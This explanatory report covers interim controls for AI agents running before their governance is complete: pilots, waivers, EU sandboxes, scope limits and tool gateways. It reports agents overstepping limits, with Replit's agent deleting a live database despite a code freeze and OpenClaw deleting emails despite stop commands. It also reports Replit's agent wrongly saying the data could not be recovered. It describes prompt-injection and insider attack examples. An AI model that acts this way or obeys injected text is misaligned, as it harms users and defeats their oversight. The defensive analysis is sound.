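# Controls for Partly Governed AI Systems: Scope Limits, Data Access, Approval Points and Monitoring Before Release

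## What is a partly governed AI system?

A partly governed AI system is one in real use that meets some, but not all, of its organisation's requirements for full production. "AI system" here means a model together with the software, data, tools and people it works through. "Production" means ordinary operation with real users, data and consequences. "Partly governed" is a working description, not a standard legal or technical term, but such systems are common. In a survey for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, the consultancy Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

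For example, a retailer's AI agent answers customers' messages about late parcels. It can look up an order, explain where the parcel is and grant a credit. A customer service manager owns the agent, and a one-page document states its purpose. But nobody outside the team that built it has tested it, and nobody has written an impact assessment, which would set out how its mistakes could affect customers. A dashboard counts the credits it grants but has no alert thresholds, so staff would not be alerted however high the count rose.

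The retailer could switch the agent off until somebody finishes the missing work. Or it could let the agent run in the meantime with limits on what it may do and what data it can reach, points where a person must approve an action, and close monitoring with a way to stop it. These are interim controls, restrictions that limit harm while a governance requirement is still unmet. The most familiar arrangement of this kind is the pilot, a trial in real conditions that is limited in size and time. Some governments have written special rules for pilots.

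### Between ungoverned use and full production

Ungoverned use is use that nobody has approved or recorded. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by the management researchers van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes how it spread at FinCo, a pseudonym for a global financial services firm. From late 2022, FinCo's staff drafted client communications and summarised reports with tools the firm had not sanctioned. Alarmed executives responded with a policy that took close to a year to write and review committees that met monthly or quarterly. A low-risk agent prototype that touched no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Frustrated teams went back to the unsanctioned tools, and unauthorised use became more widespread than before. The study covers one firm and draws on seventeen interviews, so it can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that blocking a partly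 governed system can leave an organisation with an ungoverned one.

An approved system can also become ungoverned again if an organisation forgets about it but leaves its access in place. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports on research by the firm EMA in which 47% of organisations could not reliably list all the agents they had deployed. Organisations had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and many of those pilots still had access to production systems.

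A bank's credit-limit model is a good example of full governance before launch. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how the bank's analysts document whether the training data are complete, recent and balanced, how the model treats customers near the approval threshold, and whether it disadvantages particular groups. An independent model-risk unit reviews the document, and internal audit checks that everyone followed the steps. The paper also describes a lending case in which risk teams ran 100 existing client files through each new model, and relationship managers compared its recommendations with their own before the bank approved live use.

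The US federal government provides many examples of partly governed AI, because its agencies must publish inventories of their AI. The White House budget office, OMB, directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, roughly AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. NASA has one such use, which is partly governed. In April 2026 a spokesperson said that the proper guardrails were in place, but FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* noted that NASA's own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

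It is hard to say how many more partly governed systems there are. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuild of the official file, covers 445 high-impact uses at every stage. It lists impact assessments as established for 37 uses and in progress for 91, and has no statement for the other 317. Those 317 should not be counted as failures, because a blank entry does not show that an assessment is missing, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires these answers only for fully deployed uses. The 91 in progress are probably a better indication of how common partial governance is.

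An organisation can close the gap between the controls it requires and those it has in place by requiring fewer controls. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found something close to this in hospitals. The VA classed Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to clinical visits and drafts the notes, as high-impact, so it had to have testing, an impact assessment and monitoring. Clinicians were also drafting notes with two general-purpose chat tools, but the VA did not class these as high-impact, so none of the same requirements applied. Its leaders likened them to search engines. According to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), 79 of the 135 prompts that staff had shared in one internal application were clinical. The inspectors then searched a patient-safety reporting system that receives about 180,000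 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. They did not find this reassuring, because the VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write.

It seems better to judge a system against the requirements its actual use calls for. By that standard, the chat tools were partly governed at best, even though they formally had no outstanding requirements.

### The usual requirements, and what can stand in for them

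Lists of governance requirements differ, partly in their vocabulary. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) separates evaluation (measuring behaviour under test) from compliance (meeting legal and policy obligations), and uses "governance" for ownership, approval, monitoring, audit and accountability. Most organisations want some evaluation, compliance and governance before production. Seven requirements recur across the lists, and an interim control can substitute for some much better than for others.

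| Requirement | What it settles | What can stand in for it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for the system and can switch it off | Nothing. Somebody has to run the other controls |
| Stated purpose | Which tasks and which users the system is for | Nothing. A limit on scope needs a purpose to enforce |
| Risk assessment | Who could be hurt, how badly and how likely it is | Caps on volume and loss keep an unforeseen harm small, but don't reveal who bears it |
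| Testing | How often the system errs, and with whom | A person who approves each consequential action catches some errors. The error rate stays unknown until someone counts |
| Data review | Which data the system may lawfully and safely use | Withholding the unreviewed data, which works for as long as the data stay out |
| Monitoring | Whether behaviour goes wrong in use | At low volume, a person who reads every conversation |
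| Incident plan | Who does what after a failure | A working off switch prevents further harm, but doesn't inform or compensate anyone |

The retailer's agent has the first two, the minimum needed to be considered for interim controls. For the rest, a restriction can generally limit the damage from not knowing something, but it cannot supply the knowledge. Suppose the retailer caps each credit at $50. The cap limits what the company loses when the agent is too generous, but it does not show that the agent is fair. If the agent turns down customers who write in broken English more often than others, those refusals appear as savings in the spending figures. Only a test that compares groups of customers would find the unfairness.

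*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that no agent go live until five governance deliverables are working and verified, on the grounds that adding controls later would leave months of actions with no control point. Until then, agents "perceive and propose; they do not act". The concern is reasonable, but an agent that reads real tickets and proposes real replies is already in use with requirements outstanding. The rule is therefore better understood as a very strict interim control than as a ban on partly governed systems.

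### Tool calls, credentials and prompt injection

An agent is harder to restrict than a chatbot because it takes actions. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to fetch an order or post a credit. The other program carries out the request because the agent presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets it act on that system. If the retailer's agent holds a credential that can change delivery addresses, it can change them whatever its instructions say about parcels and credits.

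Outsiders can also interfere with the system's instructions through prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a customer could end a complaint with a line telling a customer-service agent to grant the maximum credit and send the last caller's address. The agent can't avoid this risk by reading only trusted text, because its job is to read strangers' messages.

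Some attacks come through other parts of an AI system rather than the model's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical attack on a support agent much like the retailer's. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on the old permission and calls account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack doesn't require the model to give a customer a wrong answer, so a test of its answers would have missed the problem. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave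 unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

### How much harm to expect

Singapore's technology regulator treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). For a system that takes many similar actions, it helps to split those two into four factors:

**expected harm = actions × share harmful × share not stopped × loss per harmful action**

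The share harmful is the fraction of attempted actions that would do damage if they went through. The share not stopped is the fraction of these harmful actions that get past every check. The loss is the average damage from only the harmful actions that get through, a distinction that matters if reviewers catch minor mistakes but miss serious ones.

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 0.5% of them are harmful, the checks miss 40% of the harmful ones, and each miss costs $200. Then 50 actions are harmful, 20 get through, and the expected harm is 20 × $200 = $4,000 a month. If the retailer limits the agent to 1,000 actions a month and caps each loss at $50, then at the same rates five actions are harmful, two get through, and the expected harm is at most $100 a month.

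The agent still gets one action in 200 wrong, and the checks still miss two in five of those errors. The fortyfold reduction comes entirely from the limits on volume and loss, which the retailer can set itself. The retailer has to measure the error rate and the miss rate, which takes the testing and monitoring that a partly governed system tends to lack. This is a good argument for starting with limits on volume and loss, since they still work when the estimates are wrong. If the true share of harmful actions were 5%, ten times the estimate, the unrestricted agent would cost $40,000 a month and the restricted one $1,000.

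Each kind of control pulls on different factors:

- A scope limit, which restricts things like a system's tasks, users, volume or spending, lowers the number of actions or the loss from each. If it keeps the agent to easy tasks, it probably lowers the share harmful too.
- A limit on data access lowers the loss, because an agent cannot leak a record it cannot reach.
- An approval point, where an action waits until a person allows or refuses it, lowers the share not stopped.
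- Monitoring lowers the same share, but often only after the first harmful action has gone through. If someone can also undo that action, the loss falls as well.

Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's cases, sorted its internal IT requests along similar lines before its agent went live. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The first two questions concern the loss, and the third concerns the share of mistakes not stopped. Dayos assigned the agent password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, to handle without an engineer. It barred the agent from another 10%, including security changes and production deployments.

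The formula has two weaknesses. First, it counts actions one at a time, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the violations organisations care about arise from sequences of actions. Looking up a customer's address is harmless, and so is sending an email, but looking up the address and then emailing it to a stranger is a data breach. An estimate of the harmful share will therefore be too low if it judges each action separately.

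An average also hides rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing $4 million has an expected cost of $4,000 a month too, but no sensible retailer would treat it like twenty bad credits. Agents' errors also tend to occur together. Once a customer finds wording that reliably gets the agent to issue a credit and posts it online, the share of actions that are harmful can jump from 0.5% to nearly 100%, and checks tuned to ordinary mistakes may miss most of them. With 1,000 actions capped at $50 each, the worst month costs $50,000 in credits, five hundred times the expected figure. A separate ceiling of $2,000 on the month's total credits would barely affect an ordinary month and would cut that worst case by 96%. It wouldn't limit leaked addresses, which need their own ceiling, such as a limit on how many customer records the agent can open in a day.

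## When may an AI system run before its governance is complete?

The retailer with the parcel agent can mostly decide for itself when the agent may run before its governance is complete. Privacy and consumer law apply from the first message, but few laws would require it to finish an impact assessment before the agent grants a $50 credit. Governments have written stricter rules for their own agencies and for uses of AI that can seriously affect people's lives. Those rules are useful models even for organisations they don't bind, because the officials who wrote them had to consider who can grant permission, how long it lasts and what ends it.

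### Pilots and waivers in US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum also known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals for the people affected, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The deadline was 3 April 2026, and agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

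Pilots are exempt from all seven practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

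These conditions leave the agency a lot of discretion. OMB sets no maximum number of months or users, and "when possible" and "where practicable" weaken the two conditions that protect the public most. For example, a benefits office piloting a system that ranks claims for fraud review can't sensibly let claimants opt out, because the fraudulent ones would be the first to do so. The office might also decide that an appeals process is impracticable for a short trial, and OMB does not require it to write down why. The claimants' only remaining protections would then be one official's certificate and the small size of the pilot.

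There is a good argument for exempting pilots from some requirements. OMB wants testing to reflect expected real-world outcomes and the impact assessment to support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis. A pilot is often the easiest way to get that evidence, and an agency that needed all of it in advance might never be able to run one. But this argument is much stronger for testing and assessment than for training or appeals, which an agency can usually provide on the first day.

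Outside a pilot, an agency needs a waiver to skip a practice. Based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, the chief AI officer must determine in writing that complying would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver and publish a summary with the justification. Under OMB's reporting instructions, an agency that keeps a use out of its public inventory must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

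So an agency must do more paperwork to waive a single practice than to run a pilot without any of the seven. This is reasonable if pilots are small and short. But OMB doesn't define "small" or "short", so an agency that would struggle to justify a waiver has an incentive to call its system a pilot.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety components of products. It allows developers to try out such a system before it meets those requirements, either in an AI regulatory sandbox or in a real-world test outside one. A regulatory sandbox is a programme supervised by a public authority, not an isolated computing environment.

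Both changed in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. Each EU member state must now have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. In a sandbox, the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) agrees a plan with the authority, then develops and tests the system for a limited time before launch. The plan can include tests in real conditions.

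A sandbox mainly protects a provider from fines rather than exempting it from the rules. If the provider keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaching the EU AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use to speed up its formal assessment. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* allows the report to be published only if both the provider and the authority agree. The people whose data or cases were used in a trial may therefore never learn its results.

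The Act also lets some providers use personal data in a sandbox when the data were collected for another purpose. One condition is that the processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people the data describe, which WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) describes as particularly challenging. A hospital could run a new triage model over old patient records and compare its rankings with what doctors did, but it couldn't move any of those patients up or down a waiting list as a result. This is close to shadow mode, in which an organisation runs a system on live inputs and records its outputs without acting on them. Testing this way protects patients well, but it can't show how doctors would respond to the model's advice, which may be what the hospital most needs to know.

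A provider that wants to test an AI system on real decisions can do so under Article 60 of the EU AI Act. It must register the test and submit a plan covering the objectives, methods, places, people, dates and monitoring to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products. If the authority does not answer within thirty days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires express authorisation, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, according to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. The provider can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why.

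Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Law enforcement may test without consent when asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards. Suitably qualified people must oversee every test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, the provider must immediately reduce the danger, or else suspend or end the test.

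Making a decision reversible takes some work. Suppose a company tests a tool that ranks job applicants. A recruiter can disregard a low ranking only until the company fills the job. Someone would therefore need to read the low-ranked applications before the company rejects anybody, which would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Asking applicants for consent is also awkward, because they may reasonably worry that refusing will count against them.

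The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. It also added *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow tests of AI in other products, including vehicles, aircraft and machinery. A state that does so must require an agreed plan and most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and the time limit. It does not have to require that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because some, such as a car's decision not to brake, cannot be reversed. The authority that agrees the plan therefore has to be especially careful with tests that could physically injure someone.

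All of this matters less than under the original timetable, because the same amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that other duties, such as transparency, still apply on their own dates. But until the high-risk requirements take effect, a company can put a hiring tool into ordinary service without meeting them, which is easier than running an Article 60 test with a plan and informed consent.

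Under the amended Act, the European Union will apply the rules to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, so the company might never have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private ones have no such deadline. This transitional rule may permit far more partly governed AI than the sandboxes do, and for much longer.

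### Bank models, first uses of agents and phased roll-outs

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It allowed a bank's control staff to grant temporary exceptions to validation, the independent checking that a model works as intended. The agencies expected these exceptions to come with controls, such as timelines for completing the validation and limits on the model's use. This is a useful precedent for running AI systems before their governance is complete, because it combines the missing requirement, the deadline and the restriction in a single permission. A bank should check its supervisor's current guidance before relying on the 2011 text.

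The most cautious official advice on agents comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and first asking whether a simpler tool would do the job or whether the organisation could drop the task. An organisation that goes ahead should begin by giving the agent restricted access and little autonomy. It should use continuing evaluation to decide when to expand the agent's scope and when to take access away after failures. Designers should make sure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks can't move into riskier ones by itself.

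It is hard to decide what counts as low-risk. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent with the seemingly routine job of installing security patches on company devices, for which the organisation gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting important security records. A list of the agent's tasks would have shown only patching, so it seems safer to classify an agent by the worst thing its credentials allow. By that test, the retailer's parcel agent is not low-risk if its credential can also change delivery addresses. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency among the six, also warned against broad or unrestricted access in its short summary of the advice.

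The guidance is not entirely consistent about this. It limits agents to low-risk tasks, but it also recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, neither of which is low-risk. The agencies probably expect some organisations to go further than they advise and want safeguards in place for those cases. They also say that gaps in evaluation methods for agents make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If that is right, no organisation can fully test an agent at present, and even a careful one will rely partly on interim controls.

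The Australian Government has a firmer rule for its own agencies. *Statement 35* of its technical standard for AI requires them to phase the roll-out of an AI system, for example by sending some traffic to the new version and the rest to the current one, or by starting with a subset of users. The statement also requires an agency to verify that the system is ready, with tests of its code, model and data, and to follow a change process that includes approvals and an impact assessment. Although a phased roll-out can look like an American pilot, with few users and close attention, an agency can't substitute it for these checks, because the phases are there to catch what the finished checks missed.

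### The rules compared

| Rule | Who approves | How long | What protects the people affected | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot exemption | The agency's chief AI officer | "Limited", with no maximum | Small scale, a choice to opt in or out when possible, and the minimum practices where practicable | No set event. The agency decides when the pilot is over |
| US waiver | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate it | No maximum, with certification every year | A written risk assessment, a public summary, and every practice the officer has not waived | Revocation. A missed certification does not expressly cancel it |
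| EU regulatory sandbox | A public authority, which agrees the plan | A limited time, set in the plan | Supervision by the authority and the provider's liability for damage | The end of the plan, or suspension by the authority |
| EU real-world test (Article 60) | The market surveillance authority, in some countries by not replying | Six months, plus up to six more | Informed consent, withdrawal at any time, qualified oversight and reversible decisions | The time limit, or a serious incident that the provider can't mitigate |
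| Six-agency guidance on agents | The organisation itself | No period | Low-risk tasks only, and human approval of high-impact actions | Nothing automatic. The organisation should reduce access after failures |
| Australian phased roll-out | The agency, through its change process | No period | Finished checks, and few users at first | Full deployment, or a return to the earlier version |

Of these, only the Article 60 test has a fixed maximum length. It also gives a veto to an outside authority and, in most cases, to the person affected.

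In the US, an agency's chief AI officer makes the decision, but OMB also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency, which is an obvious conflict of interest. OMB chose this arrangement for speed, and slow approval does cause real problems, as FinCo found. The EU's thirty-day rule is a reasonable attempt to get an outside check without a long wait. But if the thirty days pass without a reply, it's possible that nobody outside the company has read the plan.

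### Do pilots become permanent?

Critics of conditional permission worry that a pilot, once running, never ends. This could happen because staff come to depend on the system, completing the missing assessment costs money, and nobody has a strong reason to stop until someone notices a serious failure.

It is hard to say how often AI pilots overrun, partly because the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asks agencies for each pilot's start date but not its planned end date. OMB also exempts pilots from its questions about safeguards. A member of the public could therefore work out how long a pilot has run, but not whether it has overrun or which safeguards the agency has applied.

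Comparing the inventories from year to year would show how many pilots agencies fully deployed, how many they retired and how many they kept as pilots. OMB makes this harder than necessary by letting agencies remove each use's identification number from the public version. An auditor with access to the full files could do it fairly easily.

There is better evidence that deadlines slip and that pilots keep their access after they stop. The EU's high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, after lawmakers fast-tracked it to meet that date. They had a decent reason, since the technical standards that companies needed were late, but a pilot's owner would also cite unfinished preparation. In the US, NASA's inventory still had gaps when the April 2026 deadline arrived. Many of the paused or abandoned pilots in EMA's research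 still had access to production systems. None of this shows how many pilots become permanent, but it suggests that an end date has little effect if someone has to act to enforce it.

The length of a pilot matters even when the system is well restricted, because unnoticed harms add up. At $100 a month, the retailer's capped agent would cause at most $3,600 in expected harm over three years, but that sum covers only the harms the retailer thought to include. Suppose the agent also wrongly refuses 20 customers a month because they write in broken English. A six-month pilot would affect 120 customers and a three-year pilot 720, and the retailer wouldn't know until it ran the missing test.

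### Making a permission expire

The best remedy is probably to write the permission so that the system stops if nobody does anything. The retailer's customer service manager, for example, might allow the agent to run until 31 March, with limits of 1,000 actions a month and $50 per credit. The document would put a name and a date beside each missing requirement: an independent test that compares groups of customers, an impact assessment, and alert thresholds for the dashboard. It would also list events that would end the permission early, such as a leaked address or a change to the underlying model.

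The agent's credentials would also expire on 31 March, so it could no longer grant credits from 1 April. With only a calendar reminder, the agent would keep running if the manager was too busy to read it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and the retailer would apply the same idea to the whole permission.

An automatic stop can also cause harm. If the agent handles most messages about late parcels and is shut off overnight, customers wait for days. This is presumably why OMB tells agencies to discontinue non-compliant AI "safely". The retailer could set a warning for the beginning of March and keep enough trained staff to take over. It could also remove the riskiest permissions first, so that the agent can no longer grant credits but can still look up orders for another two weeks. A hospital or a benefits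 office would need a longer handover.

The retailer also has to stop people from renewing the permission indefinitely. An American chief AI officer can recertify a waiver every year without limit, whereas an EU provider can extend a test only once, by up to six months. The EU's cap seems the better model for a pilot. The retailer could allow a single extension, signed by someone other than the agent's owner, and only if the request lists which missing requirements staff have completed since the pilot began. It should apply the limit to what the agent does, because otherwise a team could close "Parcel Assistant" in March and open "Parcel Assistant 2" in April with another six months.

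The team might also rush the impact assessment in the last week before a firm deadline. The retailer could copy a sensible precaution from M-25-21 by having someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment, and by showing the reviewer's comments to the person who accepts the risk before that person signs. The retailer should also base the deadline on how long the missing work will take. If the independent test needs three months, a four-month permission leaves some room for delay, but a twelve-month one would mostly encourage the team to start late.

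## How is an AI system kept to a limited scope?

The retailer's permission limits the parcel agent's time, volume and spending. An organisation can also restrict an AI system's purpose, users, tools, environment and network access, and it usually needs to, because limiting one dimension does little to limit the others.

| Dimension | An enforceable limit for the parcel agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
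| Purpose | The ticketing system forwards only messages about orders past their promised delivery date | People using the agent for jobs nobody has assessed, such as warranty claims |
| Users | Customers must sign in, and the website supplies the account number | A stranger asking about someone else's parcel |
| Tools | The agent has three tools, for looking up orders, tracking parcels and granting credits | Changing addresses or cancelling orders |
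| Environment | While developers are changing the agent, it works on a separate database of invented orders | A failed experiment damaging real orders |
| Network reach | The agent can connect only to its model and to the software that checks its tool calls | Sending customers' details to an outside website |
| Volume | No more than 20 actions an hour, as well as 1,000 a month | A fault that repeats hundreds of times before anyone notices |
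| Spending | At most $2,000 a month in credits and $300 in fees for the model | Many small losses adding up to a large one |
| Time | The agent's credentials work only in office hours and expire on 31 March | Errors overnight, when nobody is there to respond |

Purpose is the hardest of these to enforce, because software can't check it directly. The ticketing system has to use the delivery date as a proxy, so it would let through a ticket from a customer whose heater arrived late and then caught fire.

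This makes the limit on tools more important, since an agent that strays from its purpose can still do only what its tools allow. *Least privilege* means granting only the access that the present task needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies this principle to tools. It treats every tool an agent can see as authority the agent already holds, and argues for granting risky tools only when the task requires them. For example, the retailer could make the credit tool available only after an order lookup confirms that the parcel is late.

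Limits on users matter most when people who don't trust each other share an agent, because one of them may get it to use another's access. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can manage its user's email and calendar. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes a single trusted operator and advises people who don't trust each other to run separate copies with separate credentials.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends limiting an agent's network access by blocking every outgoing connection except a few allowed by name. The allowed connections can still carry information out. Everything the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model, and a reply to one customer can contain another customer's address.

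An agent's spending includes its running costs, which a cap on the credits it gives away would not limit. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes "Denial of Cash", in which an attacker runs up the owner's bill, for instance by making the agent loop or write extremely long outputs.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

The retailer could instead write all of these limits into the agent's instructions, which would be quicker. The agent would probably follow them most of the time, but two well-documented incidents show how this can fail.

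In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he restored them. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the app was a demonstration that used real data, and that Replit used one database for previews, testing and production.

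Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent now can't modify the production database, and for most apps it reads the live data through a read-only copy. This protection works however the agent interprets its instructions. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because if it deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from production too. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves carelessly could still lose data. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

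The second incident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) describes as the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. It began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and that the instruction to wait was lost. Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone. The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

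The developers soon changed how OpenClaw handles requests to stop. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the phrases that now halt the agent, but do not mention Yue (OpenClaw, 2026). Stop phrases help only after somebody has noticed the problem. A credential that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have saved the emails.

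Better wording would not have prevented either failure. Lemkin's agent broke an instruction he had repeated many times, and Yue's agent no longer had the instruction. Instructions can also fail through prompt injection. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out that a limit set in a prompt relies on the same model to interpret untrusted text and to enforce the limit. An attacker who changes the model's goal can therefore also change which actions it treats as forbidden.

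Models differ greatly in how often they follow injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with injected text that presented an unauthorised action as part of the task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 19% of the time on average, and the 12 cheaper ones 60%. One flagship never attempted it. Using a better model therefore helps a lot, but a retailer with thousands of routine messages has a strong reason to choose a cheap one.

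Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of harmful actions an agent attempts, but they can't be relied on to stop the rest. OpenClaw's *Agents*, a change to its documentation, likewise describes guardrails in a prompt as "soft guidance only" and attributes hard enforcement to controls such as tool policies, approvals and sandboxing.

### From a vague statement to testable rules

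Before anyone can enforce a scope, somebody has to write it down. The retailer's statement might read:

> Until 31 March, the agent answers signed-in customers' messages about late parcels. It may look up the customer's orders, explain where a parcel is and grant a credit of up to $50. It may not change a delivery address, cancel an order, write to anyone except the customer who sent the message, or respond to a report of injury. A person handles everything else.

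The agent has no tool for changing an address, but the list of forbidden actions still includes it because someone may later add such a tool and should know that the omission was deliberate. The list also covers forbidden actions that use a permitted tool. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that may adjust how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero shuts the program down, so the rules forbid that value but leave the tool available.

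People setting limits for an AI agent may require approval for doubtful actions instead of forbidding them, which postpones the decision until the agent is already working. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), some participants set standing rules for a simulated agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

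One reason may be that the categories were broad. Three of the four included actions the task required, so someone who chose "never" for spending money would have blocked part of the job. A narrow prohibition, such as "never change a delivery address", is much easier to commit to.

The permitted actions need the same precision. Suppose the first draft says that the agent should give "reasonable credits for late parcels". Nobody can test that, because two people could disagree about any particular credit. The retailer could replace it with five rules:

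1. The order belongs to the signed-in customer.
2. The carrier's record shows that the parcel is at least three days late.
3. The credit is more than zero and no more than $50 or the price of the order, whichever is lower.
4. The order has not already received a credit.
5. The month's credits, including this one, total no more than $2,000.

A tester can now write requests with known right answers. On a $200 order that meets the other rules, a $50 credit should pass and a $50.01 credit should fail. Before the pilot, the retailer can also run the rules over the credits its staff granted last year. If the rules would have refused a third of those credits, either the rules are too strict or the staff were too generous. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into checks on tool calls, uses the term "preflight" for replaying rules over recorded behaviour before deployment.

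The five rules can give the wrong result. A customer whose wedding dress arrived a day late may deserve a credit that rule 2 doesn't allow, so a person needs to handle that case. A request can also satisfy every rule and still be a mistake, for example if the customer had asked for a later delivery.

### One tool call through a gateway

The rules that limit an AI agent's scope are usually enforced by a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. For example, if a customer complains that a parcel is six days late and the agent requests a $45 credit, the gateway checks that request against the rules.

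1. The gateway identifies the agent from a credential that the retailer's platform attaches to the request. The agent can't supply its own identity, because it could then claim to be another agent with looser limits.
2. It checks that the credit tool is on this agent's list. It would refuse a tool that is missing from the list, even if the tool exists.
3. It checks the arguments, which are the details of the request, against the first four rules. It takes the customer's identity from the website's login and the delivery date from the carrier, not from the agent.
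4. It checks the budget. The agent has granted $1,900 this month, so another $45 keeps it under the $2,000 ceiling. The request also needs a unique key, so that a repeated request doesn't pay the customer twice.
5. It runs the credit tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program's actions cannot reach outside systems. The credit has to reach one such system, so the retailer opens a single connection, to its payment service.
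6. It records the agent, the customer, the arguments and the result. It records refusals too, since a burst of them may be the first sign of an attack.

If any check fails, the gateway refuses the call. It should do the same if it can't complete a check, for instance because the carrier's website is down. Otherwise an attacker could get a credit approved by causing an error.

Many developers don't get the third check unless they add it. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building agents, and of a toolkit for connecting agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but none by default checked the values in a call against a policy. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a request to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A gateway called ScopeGate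 refused the same request because the account was not on its list of allowed accounts.
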